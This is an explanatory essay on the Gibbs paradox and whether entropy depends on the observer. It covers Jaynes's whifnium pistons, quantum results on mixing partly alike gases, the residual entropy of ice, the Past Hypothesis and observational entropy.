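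In the next century, whifnium is easy to obtain, and chemists can fill bottles with pure A1 or pure A2. One chemist puts half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right, at 300 kelvin, and removes the partition. Every atom might follow the same path as in the earlier fluke, but this chemist says the entropy has risen by 5.76 joules per kelvin.

To show that this increase is more than bookkeeping, Jaynes calculated the work that it makes available. Suppose the chemist places a whifnium piston next to the partition before removing it. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides, after which it exerts no net force. A1 can't pass through, so it pushes the piston slowly to the right and doubles its own volume. The work it does is

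W₁ = ½RT ln 2 ≈ 0.5 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 864 joules

The surroundings supply the same amount of heat, which keeps the temperature constant. That amount is half of TΔS, the work that a reversible process would yield according to thermodynamics. The chemist loses the other half because A2 spread through the container without pushing on anything.

A second new element, whafnium, lets A1 through and blocks A2. With a piston of each material, A1 pushes the whifnium piston to the right while A2 pushes the whafnium piston to the left. The total work is about 1,729 joules, which equals TΔS and is enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about 176 metres. A chemist without these pistons could mix the same argon and get no work.

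The old entropy remains useful. A chemist who owns both pistons can still assign zero entropy to the mixing of argon and correctly predict every experiment that doesn't use the pistons. Using the terms of Jaynes's 1965 paper, McGlynn describes the two accounts as two thermodynamic systems that correspond to one physical system.

The example is invented, but Jaynes thought the discovery of isotopes came very close to it. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008), a book by the mathematicians Arnold Neumaier and Dennis Westra, gives hydrogen as a real case. Chemists thought hydrogen was a single substance until measurements of its thermal properties forced them to distinguish two forms, ortho- and parahydrogen, whose nuclear spins are arranged differently.

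### How to fake a violation of the second law

An informed experimenter can use the pistons to deceive someone who has never heard of whifnium. The uninformed observer can measure the argon's temperature, pressure and volume, and the heat that leaves a surrounding heat bath. By all these measurements, the argon ends in the same state as it began, so the observer concludes that its entropy has not changed. The table shows how each person would explain the same events.

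| How the argon mixes | Work obtained | Entropy change of the heat bath | Total entropy change, informed account | Total entropy change, uninformed account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pistons | 0 J | 0 J/K | +5.76 J/K | 0 J/K |
| Whifnium piston only | 864 J | −2.88 J/K | +2.88 J/K | −2.88 J/K |
| Both pistons | 1,729 J | −5.76 J/K | 0 J/K | −5.76 J/K |

When the informed experimenter uses both pistons, the uninformed observer sees 1,729 joules of heat leave the bath and turn entirely into work while nothing else seems to change, which would violate the second law. The informed experimenter sees an ordinary reversible process, in which the argon gains as much entropy as the bath loses. Slowly pushing the pistons back would use up the 1,729 joules of work, separate the argon again and return the heat to the bath.

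A third person could fool the informed experimenter in the same way. Suppose A2 consists of two kinds of atom, A2a and A2b, and only this third person has the material that separates them. If they start with the half mole of A2 separated into equal amounts of A2a and A2b and let the two gases mix against suitable pistons, they get another 864 joules of work that the informed experimenter can't explain. Someone else may be able to fool the third person too, and Jaynes saw no end to the series, because a physical system always has more macrovariables than anyone is controlling.

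Jaynes therefore restated the second law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly decrease entropy by manipulating the macrovariables that define the macrostate. Under this version, a decrease need not be impossible, or even improbable. He warned that anyone who asserts a stronger law can be fooled by a trickster, and he advised experimenters who see an apparent violation to look for the missing variable before announcing anything.

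This advice still leaves the law open to testing, even though one can always blame a variable that nobody has found, because a hidden variable has consequences that a real violation would not. Once the argon has mixed, the pistons can get no more work out of it, and separating it again takes at least as much work as the mixing provided. If the uninformed observer asks to see the demonstration again with the same argon, it will fail unless the experimenter puts the work back, whereas a true violation would work every time. The observer can thus find out that the argon had not returned to its original state without knowing anything about whifnium.

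### Was the old entropy simply wrong?

In *Entropy and knowledge*, Neumaier rejects Jaynes's interpretation, objecting that Jaynes treats a model as adequate for calculating entropy even though it clearly fails to match experiments. If a physicist ignored friction when calculating the energy of a swinging pendulum, the answer would be wrong, and everyone would blame the physicist's model rather than conclude that the energy depends on what the physicist knows.

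Neumaier gives water as an example. A model that treats water as a single substance works well for ordinary water, but it can give measurably wrong results for water prepared with an unusual amount of deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen. Neumaier concludes that the simple model is inadequate for the prepared water and that the entropy calculated from it is misleading. He says that two adequate models will always give the same entropy, and that we need knowledge only to judge whether a model applies.

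This description fits the person who watches the trick with the pistons. According to their model, the heat can't turn into work, but it does. They ought to give up the model, and Jaynes gives much the same advice when he tells them to look for the missing variable.

The objection has much less force against today's chemists, who work before anyone has found whifnium. A physicist who ignores friction can discover the mistake by watching the pendulum slow down, but no experiment open to these chemists could reveal theirs. Jaynes replies that their model correctly predicts every measurement they can make by varying the quantities they control. It is hard to see what more an adequate model would need to do. If it had to predict every experiment that anyone will ever perform, nobody could say that any substance has been modelled adequately, since there might always be another undiscovered substance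 like whifnium.

Neumaier and Westra's book makes a more careful case. It concedes that the difference between a one-substance model and a two-substance model is observable "only if we know processes which affect the different kinds differently". It adds that two models may both fit all the available experimental information and still disagree about some thermodynamic quantities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Entropy and knowledge* that adequate models always agree about entropy.

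The book still differs from Jaynes on what happens when new evidence appears. It says the old model is "simply wrong under the new conditions", although it remains valid within limits. It also says that finding the right variables is "a matter of discovery, not of subjective choice", once we have decided how accurately to describe the system.

Part of this is correct, and Jaynes could accept it. A2 dissolves in whifnium whatever anyone decides, and an experimenter using whifnium pistons has to account for the difference between A1 and A2. The facts about argon and whifnium determine which variables matter for a given set of experiments. But they don't determine which experiments to consider, and a chemist who never uses the pistons is not making a mistake. The entropy of mixing is zero for experiments without whifnium but not for those that use it to separate A1 from A2, though the argon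 is the same in both.

### Knowledge without tools

McGlynn says that the experimenter who treats the argon as a single gas lacks the "knowledge and/or means and/or desire" to distinguish A1 from A2. Jaynes also did not separate knowledge from means, either here or in 1965. He defended the connection between entropy and information by comparing physics to fishing. The number of fish that someone catches, he argued, is an objective fact, but it depends on what they know about fish. That is true, but an expert on fish also needs a rod or a net, just as the person who knew every molecule in Yudkowsky's glass of water needed a device to act on them.

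Suppose that a completely reliable source tells a chemist that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, but that no whifnium exists. The chemist still can't get any work from mixing them. *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek, 2025) studies this kind of situation mathematically. It defines an observer by the measurements they can make, and the observer's entropy by how many microstates those measurements fail to distinguish. An observer who learns that there are two types of particle must count more microstates, so the entropy they assign jumps. But if they still can't measure any difference between the types, then under the assumptions of the proof they can extract no more work than before. As the system evolves, they also record the same change in entropy as an observer who doesn't know about the two types.

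In this model, a belief alone can change the value an observer assigns to the entropy, but not how much the entropy rises or how much work the observer can get. An observer with sharper measurements can get more work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when the two observers' entropies are close, the extra work is approximately the difference in entropy multiplied by a temperature, much as it is for Jaynes's pistons.

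*Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (Yadin, Morris and Adesso, 2020) also defines its observers by what they can do. The informed observer can access both the particles' positions and a property that distinguishes the two gases, while the ignorant observer can access only the positions. The ignorant observer can get no more work from two different classical gases than from one, as Jaynes had said, but can get more if the gases are quantum.

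Conversely, a mechanic might have the tools but not the knowledge, taking the whifnium piston for ordinary steel and never having heard of A1 or A2. If the mechanic happens to fit it between the two gases, A1 will still push it along and do 864 joules of work. Knowledge matters when it affects how people use their tools. With two pistons, for example, the whifnium one must be on the side towards which A1 expands. If the mechanic fits them the other way round, the gases press the pistons against each other and do no work. Someone who knows which gas is where can avoid this mistake, but so could a machine with the correct layout built in.

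The whifnium example therefore supports the claim that entropy depends on which variables an experimenter can control. Myrvold's term "means-relative" describes this dependence well. The example does not support the claim that entropy depends on belief alone. The two claims are easy to confuse in Jaynes's telling because chemists gain a new belief and a new tool at the same time when they discover whifnium.

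Which entropy to use depends on the purpose as well as the tools available, as it did for Grad's aerodynamicist. Corti points out that engineers who analyse turbines use tables of the entropy of steam that ignore its being a mixture of normal and heavy water. Industrial plants can separate the two, but a turbine doesn't, so the tables predict its output correctly. The Dutch physicist Nico van Kampen, whom Wills quotes, wrote that the right expression for the entropy depends on whether the experimenter is both able and willing to make a distinction. Being willing here means deciding which processes to analyse.

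## Does quantum mechanics settle the mixing problem?

The name "Gibbs paradox" refers to two puzzles, one about mixing gases and one about whether doubling the amount of a gas doubles its entropy. Many physics textbooks say that quantum mechanics resolved the paradox, but they mostly mean the second puzzle, which can be solved without quantum theory. Jaynes's argument is about mixing, and it might depend on an outdated theory of gases if quantum mechanics had resolved that puzzle too. Quantum theory does change how much work some observers can get from mixing two gases.

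### Why the entropy fails to double

Suppose a container of volume V holds N molecules of an ideal gas. Each molecule can be anywhere in the container, so the phase-space volume W is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times. Boltzmann's formula then gives

S = Nk ln V + Nc

where c depends on the temperature and the mass of a molecule but not on V or N. Two such containers side by side have a total entropy of 2Nk ln V + 2Nc. If we remove the partition between them, 2N molecules share a volume of 2V, and the formula gives 2Nk ln 2V + 2Nc, which is larger by 2Nk ln 2.

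Physicists call a quantity extensive if it doubles when the system doubles, as mass does. This entropy is not extensive, so removing a partition between two samples of the same gas would raise the entropy, and putting the partition back would lower it again, in violation of the second law.

The usual repair is to divide W by N!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. The original count treats the molecules as if they carried labels, so exchanging two of them produces a new microstate. There are N! ways to assign N labels, and dividing by N! counts all the relabelled versions as one. For large N, Stirling's approximation says that ln N! is close to N ln N − N, so

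S = k ln(Vᴺ/N!) + Nc ≈ Nk ln(V/N) + N(c + k)

Doubling both V and N leaves V/N unchanged, so the entropy doubles, and removing the partition makes no difference. With exact factorials, a small increase remains, about 2.5k for 50 molecules on each side and about 28k for half a mole on each side. Without the division by N!, the increase in the half-mole case is 4 × 10²³ k.

Gibbs introduced the division by N! in 1902 so that mixing two samples of one gas would not raise the entropy. Murashita and Ueda (2015), in *The Gibbs paradox revisited from the fluctuation theorem with absolute irreversibility*, describe how Planck later connected it with quantum theory, in which exchanging two identical particles does not produce a new state. Schrödinger wrote that such an exchange "is not a real event", and many textbooks now give this as the reason for the division.

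### What Clausius's formula leaves open

Clausius's formula adds up heat divided by temperature along a path on which no gas enters or leaves. For an ideal gas, this determines how the entropy depends on temperature and volume. But we can add any function of N to the entropy, and every prediction about a sealed container stays the same. Jaynes credits the physicist Wolfgang Pauli with noticing this gap. If we write the extra term as kf(N) and require the entropy to be extensive, then

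f(N) = Nf(1) − N ln N

By Stirling's approximation, this has the same effect as dividing by N!, apart from a constant entropy per molecule. The division therefore follows from requiring extensivity, whatever the molecules are like. Jaynes stressed that extensivity is an additional condition that physical systems don't always satisfy. It fails for systems with long-range forces such as gravity, and it is only approximate for ordinary matter because surfaces also contribute to the entropy.

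The entropy calculated from quantum statistical mechanics could also differ from Clausius's by a function of N, so Pauli's gap remains. Van Kampen, whom Murashita and Ueda quote, wrote that in quantum mechanics the paradox "is only less manifest". Quantum counting gives an extensive entropy for an ordinary gas without any extra division, so it is easy to overlook that the count still has to be connected to measurements of heat.

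To make that connection, we need a reversible process in which N changes. Van Kampen pointed out that for two samples of one gas, we can open a channel between the containers. For two different gases, opening a channel is irreversible, so we need selective membranes instead. The appropriate process depends on whether the experimenter treats the gases as different, so the entropy again depends on the observer.

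The factor N! also appears if we count labelled molecules in a small container connected to a large reservoir. If there are M molecules in total and N are in the container, there are M!/(N!(M − N)!) ways to choose which ones. Van Kampen derived the factor this way. The molecules keep their labels throughout, and the N! appears because we specify only how many are in the container, not which ones.

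Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, conclude that the entropy is correct with or without dividing the count of microstates by N!, so the division is not a correction. In their account, the undivided count gives the information needed to specify a microstate of labelled particles, and the divided count gives the information needed if we ignore the labels. The two entropies differ by k ln N! but lead to the same thermodynamics as long as N is fixed.

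We need the divided count when molecules move between a liquid and its vapour. The chemical potential governs the exchange of particles much as temperature governs the exchange of heat, and it should not depend on sample size. Tseng and Caticha show that only the entropy that ignores labels gives a chemical potential with this property. So experiments bear on the choice, but only because nobody tracks which molecules moved in those experiments.

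### Milk

Milk is a colloid, a suspension of fat droplets in water. No two droplets look exactly alike under an electron microscope, so exchanging two of them produces a different state in both quantum and classical mechanics. Murashita and Ueda say that the division by N! is still needed to explain experiments on colloids. If the division depended on quantum indistinguishability, it should not apply to colloids like milk.

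Tseng and Caticha explain that crude measurements of milk don't register the differences between droplets, so we can group together all the microstates that differ only by exchanging droplets. For N droplets, this means dividing the number of microstates by N!. If a better instrument later reveals two kinds of droplet, with Nₐ of one and N_b of the other, we should divide by Nₐ!N_b! instead. For equal numbers of each kind, this raises the entropy by about k ln 2 per droplet, the same as the entropy of mixing for two gases.

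If we treated every droplet as a separate kind, we would not divide at all, and the entropy would again fail to be extensive. That would be the right entropy for an experimenter with a separate membrane for every droplet. For them, pouring two glasses of milk together would be irreversible, because restoring the original state would mean returning each droplet to the glass it came from.

Murashita and Ueda give a formula for small systems, in which extensivity fails and so can't be used to find f(N). They start from a theorem that relates the work done in repeated runs of a process to the change in free energy, the energy available for work at a fixed temperature. When two ideal gases mix without doing any work, the theorem reduces to

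ΔS = −k ln P

where P is the probability that putting the partition back restores the original state. For the earlier example of 50 molecules from each side, P is about 8% if the gases are identical, so the entropy rises by 2.5k, exactly the remainder from the factorials. If the gases are different, P is about one in 10³⁰ and the entropy rises by 69.3k. Murashita and Ueda don't claim that the theorem tells us what counts as the original state. They say that we have to define it by the operations available, and that any resolution of the paradox must do this.

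### Is the division needed at all?

Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, avoids dividing by N! and uses only the rule that all accessible microstates of the same energy are equally probable. Suppose that N molecules of the same gas are on each side of a partition. There are (2N)!/(N!)² possibilities for which molecules are on which side. Since we don't know which one is actual, Zhang argues that the initial count should include them all.

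By Stirling's approximation, this adds 2Nk ln 2 to the entropy before the partition is removed. The entropy afterwards exceeds the sum for two separate containers by the same amount, so removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged. In Zhang's interpretation, we don't know which side each molecule is on beforehand, and we are equally ignorant of where it is in the whole container afterwards. If the gases are different, we know at the start which molecules are on which side. Removing the partition destroys that information, and the entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2.

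This works, but it makes the same predictions as the textbook method. Dividing by N! for each side and by (2N)! for the whole container changes the ratio of the two counts by the same factor, (2N)!/(N!)². Unlike the textbook entropy, Zhang's entropy is not additive. Two bottles of hydrogen together have more entropy than the sum of their separate entropies, so chemists could no longer add up values from a table.

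Like Corti, Zhang points out that a membrane that could separate molecules by which side they came from would yield work even from two samples of the same gas. Zhang considers such a membrane possible in principle because classical particles have properties that distinguish them. Quantum theory limits which membranes anyone could build, because two helium atoms in the same internal state have no distinguishing properties for a membrane to respond to. But dividing by N! doesn't depend on that limit, since it also works for milk.

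### Gases that are partly alike

Classical thermodynamics treats two gases as either different or identical, however similar they are. Quantum theory allows intermediate cases. The atoms of two gases can be of the same element but in different internal states that partly overlap, so that no measurement on a single atom can determine with certainty which of the two states it was in. The overlap ranges from 0 for states that a measurement can always distinguish to 1 for identical states.

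The von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of the Gibbs entropy, falls smoothly to zero as the overlap approaches 1. Some physicists took this to remove the sudden drop in the entropy of mixing. Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen dispute this in *Explanation of the Gibbs paradox within the framework of quantum thermodynamics*. They argue that once atoms in partly overlapping states have mixed, no reversible process can separate them. Clausius's formula requires a reversible path, so here it gives no entropy of mixing to compare with the von Neumann entropy.

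They calculate work instead. In their simplest example, each atom has two energy levels separated by an energy ε. Before mixing, an experimenter can apply a different field to each gas, chosen to bring its atoms to the lower level and collect the energy they give up. After mixing, any field acts on all the atoms alike, so the experimenter can collect less. For pure states and equal amounts of the two gases, the loss per atom is

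ΔW = (ε/2)(1 − overlap)

If the overlap is 0, mixing reduces the extractable work by half of ε per atom. If it is 0.9, the reduction is a twentieth of ε, and it falls to zero without a sudden drop as the gases become identical. But this work comes only from the atoms' internal states, not from the expansion that drives Jaynes's pistons, so the result answers a question about work rather than the original one about entropy.

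The loss also depends on the experimenter's instruments, and sometimes in a surprising direction. Take two gases with an overlap of 0.8, in which 80% of the atoms in one gas and 20% in the other would be found in the upper level. One experimenter can control the internal states completely. Another has a cruder instrument that can only exchange the populations of the two levels. The formulas of Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen give the following results:

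| Instrument | Work per atom before mixing | Work per atom after mixing | Loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control | 0.5ε | 0.4ε | 0.1ε |
| Can only exchange populations | 0.3ε | 0 | 0.3ε |

The experimenter with the better instrument always extracts more work, but the one with the cruder instrument loses more by mixing. After mixing, half the atoms are in each level, so the cruder instrument can't extract work by exchanging the populations. An experimenter with complete control can still use the quantum relation between the two levels, which the populations don't show. The result therefore still depends on the experimenter, even though it is now continuous.

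### Work from a hidden difference

Yadin and colleagues return to the work that gases do as they spread out. In their model, particles occupy cells of equal energy in the two halves of a box. Each particle also has a hidden property that is either "up" or "down". (For Jaynes's argon, this property would be whatever makes one kind of argon dissolve in whifnium.) All the particles on the left start as up and those on the right as down. As before, the ignorant observer can act only on the particles' positions.

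The particles are all bosons or all fermions, the two classes of identical particles in quantum theory. Exchanging two bosons must leave their complete quantum state unchanged, while exchanging two fermions must reverse its sign. The complete state has a part for the positions and a part for the hidden property. Exchanging two bosons must therefore either leave both parts unchanged or reverse the sign of both. Exchanging two fermions must reverse the sign of exactly one. In either case, how the position part behaves under exchange is correlated with how the hidden part behaves.

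If both particles are up, the hidden part never changes sign, so the position part of two bosons never does either. If one is up and the other down, the position part has a probability of one half of changing sign when the particles are exchanged. The observer can use a beam splitter, a device that gives each particle two possible ways out, to tell whether the sign changes. The particles leave separately if it does and together if it doesn't. For photons, this is called the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, and physicists can use it to detect whether two photons have similar polarisations without measuring either polarisation.

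With more particles, there are more patterns of this kind. Two up and two down particles in four cells, for example, can be arranged in six ways, and a classical observer who can't detect the hidden property sees all six as the same. The quantum observer can distinguish six states, as many as the informed observer can, although each state combines several arrangements.

Yadin and colleagues find that this nearly eliminates the ignorant observer's disadvantage when there are many particles and the gas is very dilute, with far more cells than the square of the number of particles. If n particles start on each side, the informed observer assigns an entropy increase of 2nk ln 2. The ignorant observer's increase is smaller by only about k(½ ln n + 0.6). For 100 particles on each side, their formulas give:

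| What the observer can do | Entropy increase from mixing |
|---|---|
| Act on positions and the hidden property | 138.6k |
| Carry out any allowed quantum operation on positions | 135.7k |
| Only count the particles in each cell | 2.9k |

Multiplying an entry by the temperature gives the maximum average work for that observer. The shortfall in the middle row grows so slowly that it becomes negligible for a macroscopic gas. But small systems behave differently. With one boson on each side, the ignorant observer gets slightly less work from two different particles than from two identical ones.

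These results assume that the ignorant observer has extraordinary control over positions. The operations may couple all the particles at once to a heat bath and a device that stores work, as long as they treat every particle alike and do not affect the hidden property. They must also act differently on entangled states of many cells that counting particles cannot tell apart. Yadin and colleagues say that building such a process could be as hard as building a universal quantum computer, unless the system has convenient symmetries. They suggest that ultracold atoms held in place by laser light might provide a way to test the effect.

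### What happens with simpler equipment

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also study quantum particles, but their uninformed observers can measure only how many particles are in each half of the box. When equal numbers of two kinds mix, the informed observer sees the usual entropy increase of k ln 2 per particle, and the uninformed observers see none. This doesn't contradict Yadin and colleagues, because the observers in the two models have different abilities. Both models include exchange symmetry, but it helps only observers whose equipment can detect its effects.

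In *Colloquium*, a review of identical particles in quantum technology, Piccolini, Karczewski and colleagues (2026) compare the result of Yadin and colleagues with a design for a device by Zoë Holmes and colleagues. In the device, two gases of photons push against membranes mounted on springs, and each membrane lets one polarisation through and reflects the other. The work falls smoothly to zero as the polarisations become alike. Piccolini and colleagues call the two results complementary, since Yadin and colleagues give an upper limit on the work and Holmes and colleagues give the output of a particular machine. But the device can't test whether an ignorant observer could do as well because, as Yadin and colleagues had already pointed out, only an informed observer has a membrane that responds to polarisation.

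The review concludes that quantum statistics are a thermodynamic resource "beyond the observer's knowledge", and says that the entropy of mixing vanishes only for classical particles. But in the model of Yadin and colleagues, the entropy of mixing is also negligible for two samples of a truly identical quantum gas. The quantum effect only makes a hidden difference between gases useful when that difference is real.

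The ignorant observer can benefit without being able to measure the hidden property, but the benefit still depends on what the observer can do. In the example with 100 particles on each side, full control of positions closes almost all of the gap between the ignorant and informed observers, but a gap of more than 130k remains between observers with that control and those who can only count particles. Quantum theory therefore changes the size of the ignorant observer's disadvantage and which abilities matter, but it does not give the mixture a single entropy that holds for everyone.

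It also makes the observer's ignorance hard to maintain. An observer who expected 2.9kT of work from one gas but obtained 135.7kT would have good evidence that there were two gases, even without equipment that could tell up particles from down ones.

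## What is the case that entropy is a property of the system?

Two chemists who measure the entropy of the same substance in different laboratories get the same answer, even if they disagree about what entropy is. Kenneth and Jonathan Denbigh, in *Entropy in Relation to Incomplete Knowledge* (1985), defended the objectivity of entropy partly by pointing to such agreement. Jaynes could accept this agreement, since on his view two laboratories that control the same variables should get the same result. A defender of objective entropy therefore also has to show that the system determines which variables count, or that the choice of variables makes little difference.

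### Measuring entropy with a heater

A chemist can measure a sample's entropy without referring to microstates or to anyone's beliefs, using only an insulated vessel, an electric heater and a thermometer. The chemist cools the sample to within a few degrees of absolute zero, adds a small, known amount of heat and records how far the temperature rises, then uses Clausius's formula to turn these readings into a running total of entropy. While the sample melts, it absorbs heat at a constant temperature. A mole of ice absorbs about 6,010 joules at 273 kelvin, which adds 22.0 joules per kelvin to the total.

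In 1936, William Giauque and J. W. Stout published measurements of this kind for water. The total entropy gained from absolute zero up to steam at 25 °C came to 185.3 joules per kelvin per mole. Statistical mechanics predicts 188.7, based on energy levels from the spectrum of steam, so the measured total was about 3.4 too low.

Linus Pauling had explained the gap a year earlier. In ice, each oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours, and one hydrogen lies on the line to each of them. The hydrogen is closer to one end of the line than the other, and every oxygen has exactly two hydrogens close to it. N molecules of ice contain 2N hydrogens with two possible positions each, so there would be 4ᴺ arrangements without this rule. The four hydrogens around one oxygen can be near or far in 16 ways, and 6 of those have two near and two far. If we treat the oxygens as independent, a fraction 6/16 of the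 arrangements obeys the rule at each oxygen, so

W = 4ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

For a mole of ice, k log W is R ln(3/2), or 3.37 joules per kelvin, though more exact counts give about 3.41. As ice cools, its hydrogens get stuck in whatever arrangement they have, so this entropy remains at absolute zero. The calorimetric total omits it because that total includes only the entropy gained on warming from absolute zero.

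This is good evidence for the objective view. Nobody chose to include the hydrogen arrangements, and the gap would have appeared even if Giauque and Stout had never heard of them. Jaynes could reply that the gap appears only when we compare ice with steam, in which the arrangements no longer exist. Someone who only heated and cooled ice could leave out the 3.4 joules per kelvin and still predict every measurement.

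### What the tables leave out

Chemists do leave out other contributions of the same size. Natural chlorine is about 76% chlorine-35 and 24% chlorine-37. By the formula for the entropy of mixing, this adds

−R(0.758 ln 0.758 + 0.242 ln 0.242) ≈ 4.6 joules per kelvin

per mole of atoms, which is more than the residual entropy of ice. Standard tables omit it. They also omit the entropy of nuclear spins. Each hydrogen nucleus has two spin states, so the tabulated 130.68 joules per kelvin for a mole of hydrogen gas leaves out 2R ln 2, or about 11.5.

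These omissions are harmless in ordinary chemistry because the missing amounts depend only on how many atoms of each element are present, and reactions don't change those numbers. When hydrogen and chlorine combine to form hydrogen chloride, the same number of chlorine atoms, with the same mixture of isotopes, is present before and after, so the missing terms cancel and the predicted equilibrium is correct. But the terms don't cancel when chlorine's isotopes are separated, which takes at least 298 × 4.6, or about 1,370, joules of work per mole of atoms at room temperature.

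Entropy tables include the arrangement of hydrogens in ice because melting and boiling destroy it, but they exclude the arrangement of isotopes in chlorine, which ordinary reactions leave unchanged. The same reasoning applies to Jaynes's two kinds of argon. A defender of objective entropy can reply that the tables are abbreviated and that the true entropy of chlorine includes every term. This is convincing for isotopes and spins, since physicists know what the tables omit and can add it back, but less convincing for differences that nobody has discovered. And even a complete list of microstates would not determine how to group them into macrostates.

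### An entropy for every microstate

Albert and Goldstein and colleagues start from that grouping. Once it is fixed, every microstate has a Boltzmann entropy, whatever anyone knows.

Goldstein and colleagues use a heater to show why they prefer this to an entropy of beliefs. An isolated room contains a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. If it is off, the room's entropy after ten minutes is still S₁. If it is on, the battery is flat, the air is hot and the entropy has a higher value, S₃. Someone who gives each case a probability of one half would calculate a Gibbs entropy of

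(S₁ + S₃)/2 + k ln 2

The room never has this entropy. The same problem arises if a mechanical coin toss decides whether the heater comes on, so replacing beliefs with frequencies doesn't help. But Jaynes's 1965 experimental entropy comes from the measured macrostate, so with a thermometer in the room, he would also get S₁ or S₃. The example counts against defining entropy as ignorance, not against his claim about variables.

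The Boltzmannian account also explains, without mentioning an observer, why entropy rises. A macrostate is usually much larger than all the smaller macrostates combined. Because the dynamics preserve phase-space volume (Liouville's theorem), only a tiny minority of the microstates that start in the larger macrostate can fit into the smaller ones, so almost all must end up in macrostates of equal or greater entropy. Goldstein and colleagues expect exceptions to be rare, slight and brief until the system has been in equilibrium for an extraordinarily long time.

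For a dilute gas of hard spheres, Oscar Lanford proved in the 1970s that most microstates follow Boltzmann's equation for the approach to equilibrium. His proof covers only about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions. Goldstein and colleagues believe the result holds for much longer, but nobody has proved it.

### The Past Hypothesis

The counting argument works equally well backwards in time. Most microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a higher entropy later and also come from a higher entropy earlier. If we knew only the present macrostate and treated its microstates as equally probable, we would have to conclude that the cube had formed by chance in lukewarm water.

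To avoid this, Albert, like Goldstein and colleagues, adopts the *Past Hypothesis*, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. Roger Penrose estimated that this initial entropy was about 10¹²³ k below the maximum. Both accounts also need an assumption about the initial microstate. Albert gives the possible microstates a uniform probability distribution, whereas Goldstein and colleagues say only that the actual one was typical, meaning that it behaved as most of them would. They compare the initial microstate to the number π, whose digits look random even though nobody drew them at random. Many different probability distributions agree about what is typical, so their version does not require a single correct distribution.

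Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, object that this argument "only works once". After the entropy has risen, the microstate lies in a larger macrostate but is not typical of it, because most microstates there did not come from such an orderly past. So typicality gives no reason to expect a further rise. Goldstein and colleagues reply that the microstate is unusual only in ways that concern past collisions and should behave typically in future ones. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture for times longer than Lanford's proof covers.

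The philosopher John Earman argued in *The "Past Hypothesis": Not Even False* (2006) that the hypothesis isn't clear enough to be true or false, because physicists don't have a well-defined Boltzmann entropy for the early universe, where gravity and general relativity are essential. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what the initial macrostate was. Parrondo, in *Two Notes on the Foundations of Thermodynamics* (2025), proposes to do without the hypothesis and traces low-entropy states to transitions that break a symmetry as the surroundings cool.

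Earman's criticism threatens the explanation of why entropy rises towards the future, not the entropy of a cup of coffee today. Jaynes's proofs need no assumption about the early universe because they begin with someone who prepares a system and measures it later. But they assume that people can prepare the beginning of an experiment and not its end. The Past Hypothesis is meant to explain asymmetries like this one, so the Boltzmannian account aims to explain more than Jaynes's does.

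### How much difference does the choice make?

Some of the freedom in defining entropy has no physical consequences. W is a volume, so its value depends on the size of the cells in which we measure it. Suppose one physicist's cells are 1,000 times smaller per molecule than another's. For N molecules, the first physicist's W is larger by a factor of 1,000ᴺ in every macrostate, so every entropy is higher by the same Nk ln 1,000. Differences in entropy at a fixed number of molecules don't change. Goldstein and colleagues note that the dependence on cell size disappears in quantum theory, where physicists count discrete states.

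The precision of the instruments also makes little difference to the entropy of most microstates. Suppose we measure ten macrovariables a million times more precisely, which divides a macrostate into 10⁶⁰ smaller ones. The smaller macrostates that are less than a millionth of the average size together contain at most a millionth of the microstates. So for at least 999,999 microstates in a million, the entropy falls by no more than k ln 10⁶⁶, or about 152k. By comparison, a mole of helium at room temperature has an entropy of about 9 × 10²⁴ k.

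The same reasoning applies to new macrovariables, provided they don't create too many macrostates, and it explains why most reasonable choices of variables give about the same entropy for a system that has settled into equilibrium. A few microstates are exceptions, and experimenters can produce them on purpose. Only about one in a billion of the coin lists with 50 heads has 40 of them in the first half of the tray, yet someone can easily lay out the coins that way. A chemist who puts A1 on the left and A2 on the right has likewise prepared a very rare arrangement of the argon atoms. The choice of variables matters in Jaynes's examples because the experimenter has prepared an unusual microstate.

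### States that look disordered under almost any description

*Observational entropy* is a general way to compare descriptions. If a measurement finds the system in macrostate i with probability pᵢ, and that macrostate has volume Vᵢ, the observational entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ

These sums leave out k. The first is the uncertainty about the macrostate, and the second is the average Boltzmann entropy. Suppose a machine lays out a tray of coins with either 40 heads in one half and 10 in the other, or 25 in each, with equal probability. For someone who counts the heads in each half, the average Boltzmann entropy is 80.1 bits and the uncertainty is 1 bit, for a sum of 81.1 bits. For someone who counts only the total, the macrostate is always "50 heads" and the entropy is 96.3 bits. Goldstein and colleagues object to such averages for the same reason as in the heater example, because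 any one tray has either 66.5 or 93.7 bits when we count by halves.

A finer description never raises the observational entropy. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) states this as a theorem for classical systems, and *Observational entropy, coarse quantum states, and Petz recovery* (2022) extends it to general quantum measurements. If we can work out the result of a coarse measurement from a fine one, the fine one gives at least as much information. The entropy stays the same only if the probability was already spread evenly over the microstates within each coarse macrostate, so that the extra detail adds no information.

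Observational entropy also obeys a simple second law. It is never smaller than the Gibbs entropy, and *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* notes that the two are equal when the probability is evenly spread within each macrostate. If an isolated system starts that way, its observational entropy can't later fall below its starting value, because its Gibbs entropy stays constant. Like the argument from typicality, this compares later times only with the start, so it doesn't show that the entropy keeps rising.

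Schindler and colleagues asked whether some states have high entropy under nearly every coarse description. They simulated a two-dimensional gas of hard spheres from several starting states, each orderly in a different way. In one, the velocities already had high entropy but the positions did not. They calculated the entropy under several descriptions, including the distributions of positions, speeds and velocities, and the division of energy between two parts of the gas. From every starting state, the gas ended with nearly the maximum entropy under all of these descriptions. When they switched off the collisions, the entropy rose under some descriptions but not others.

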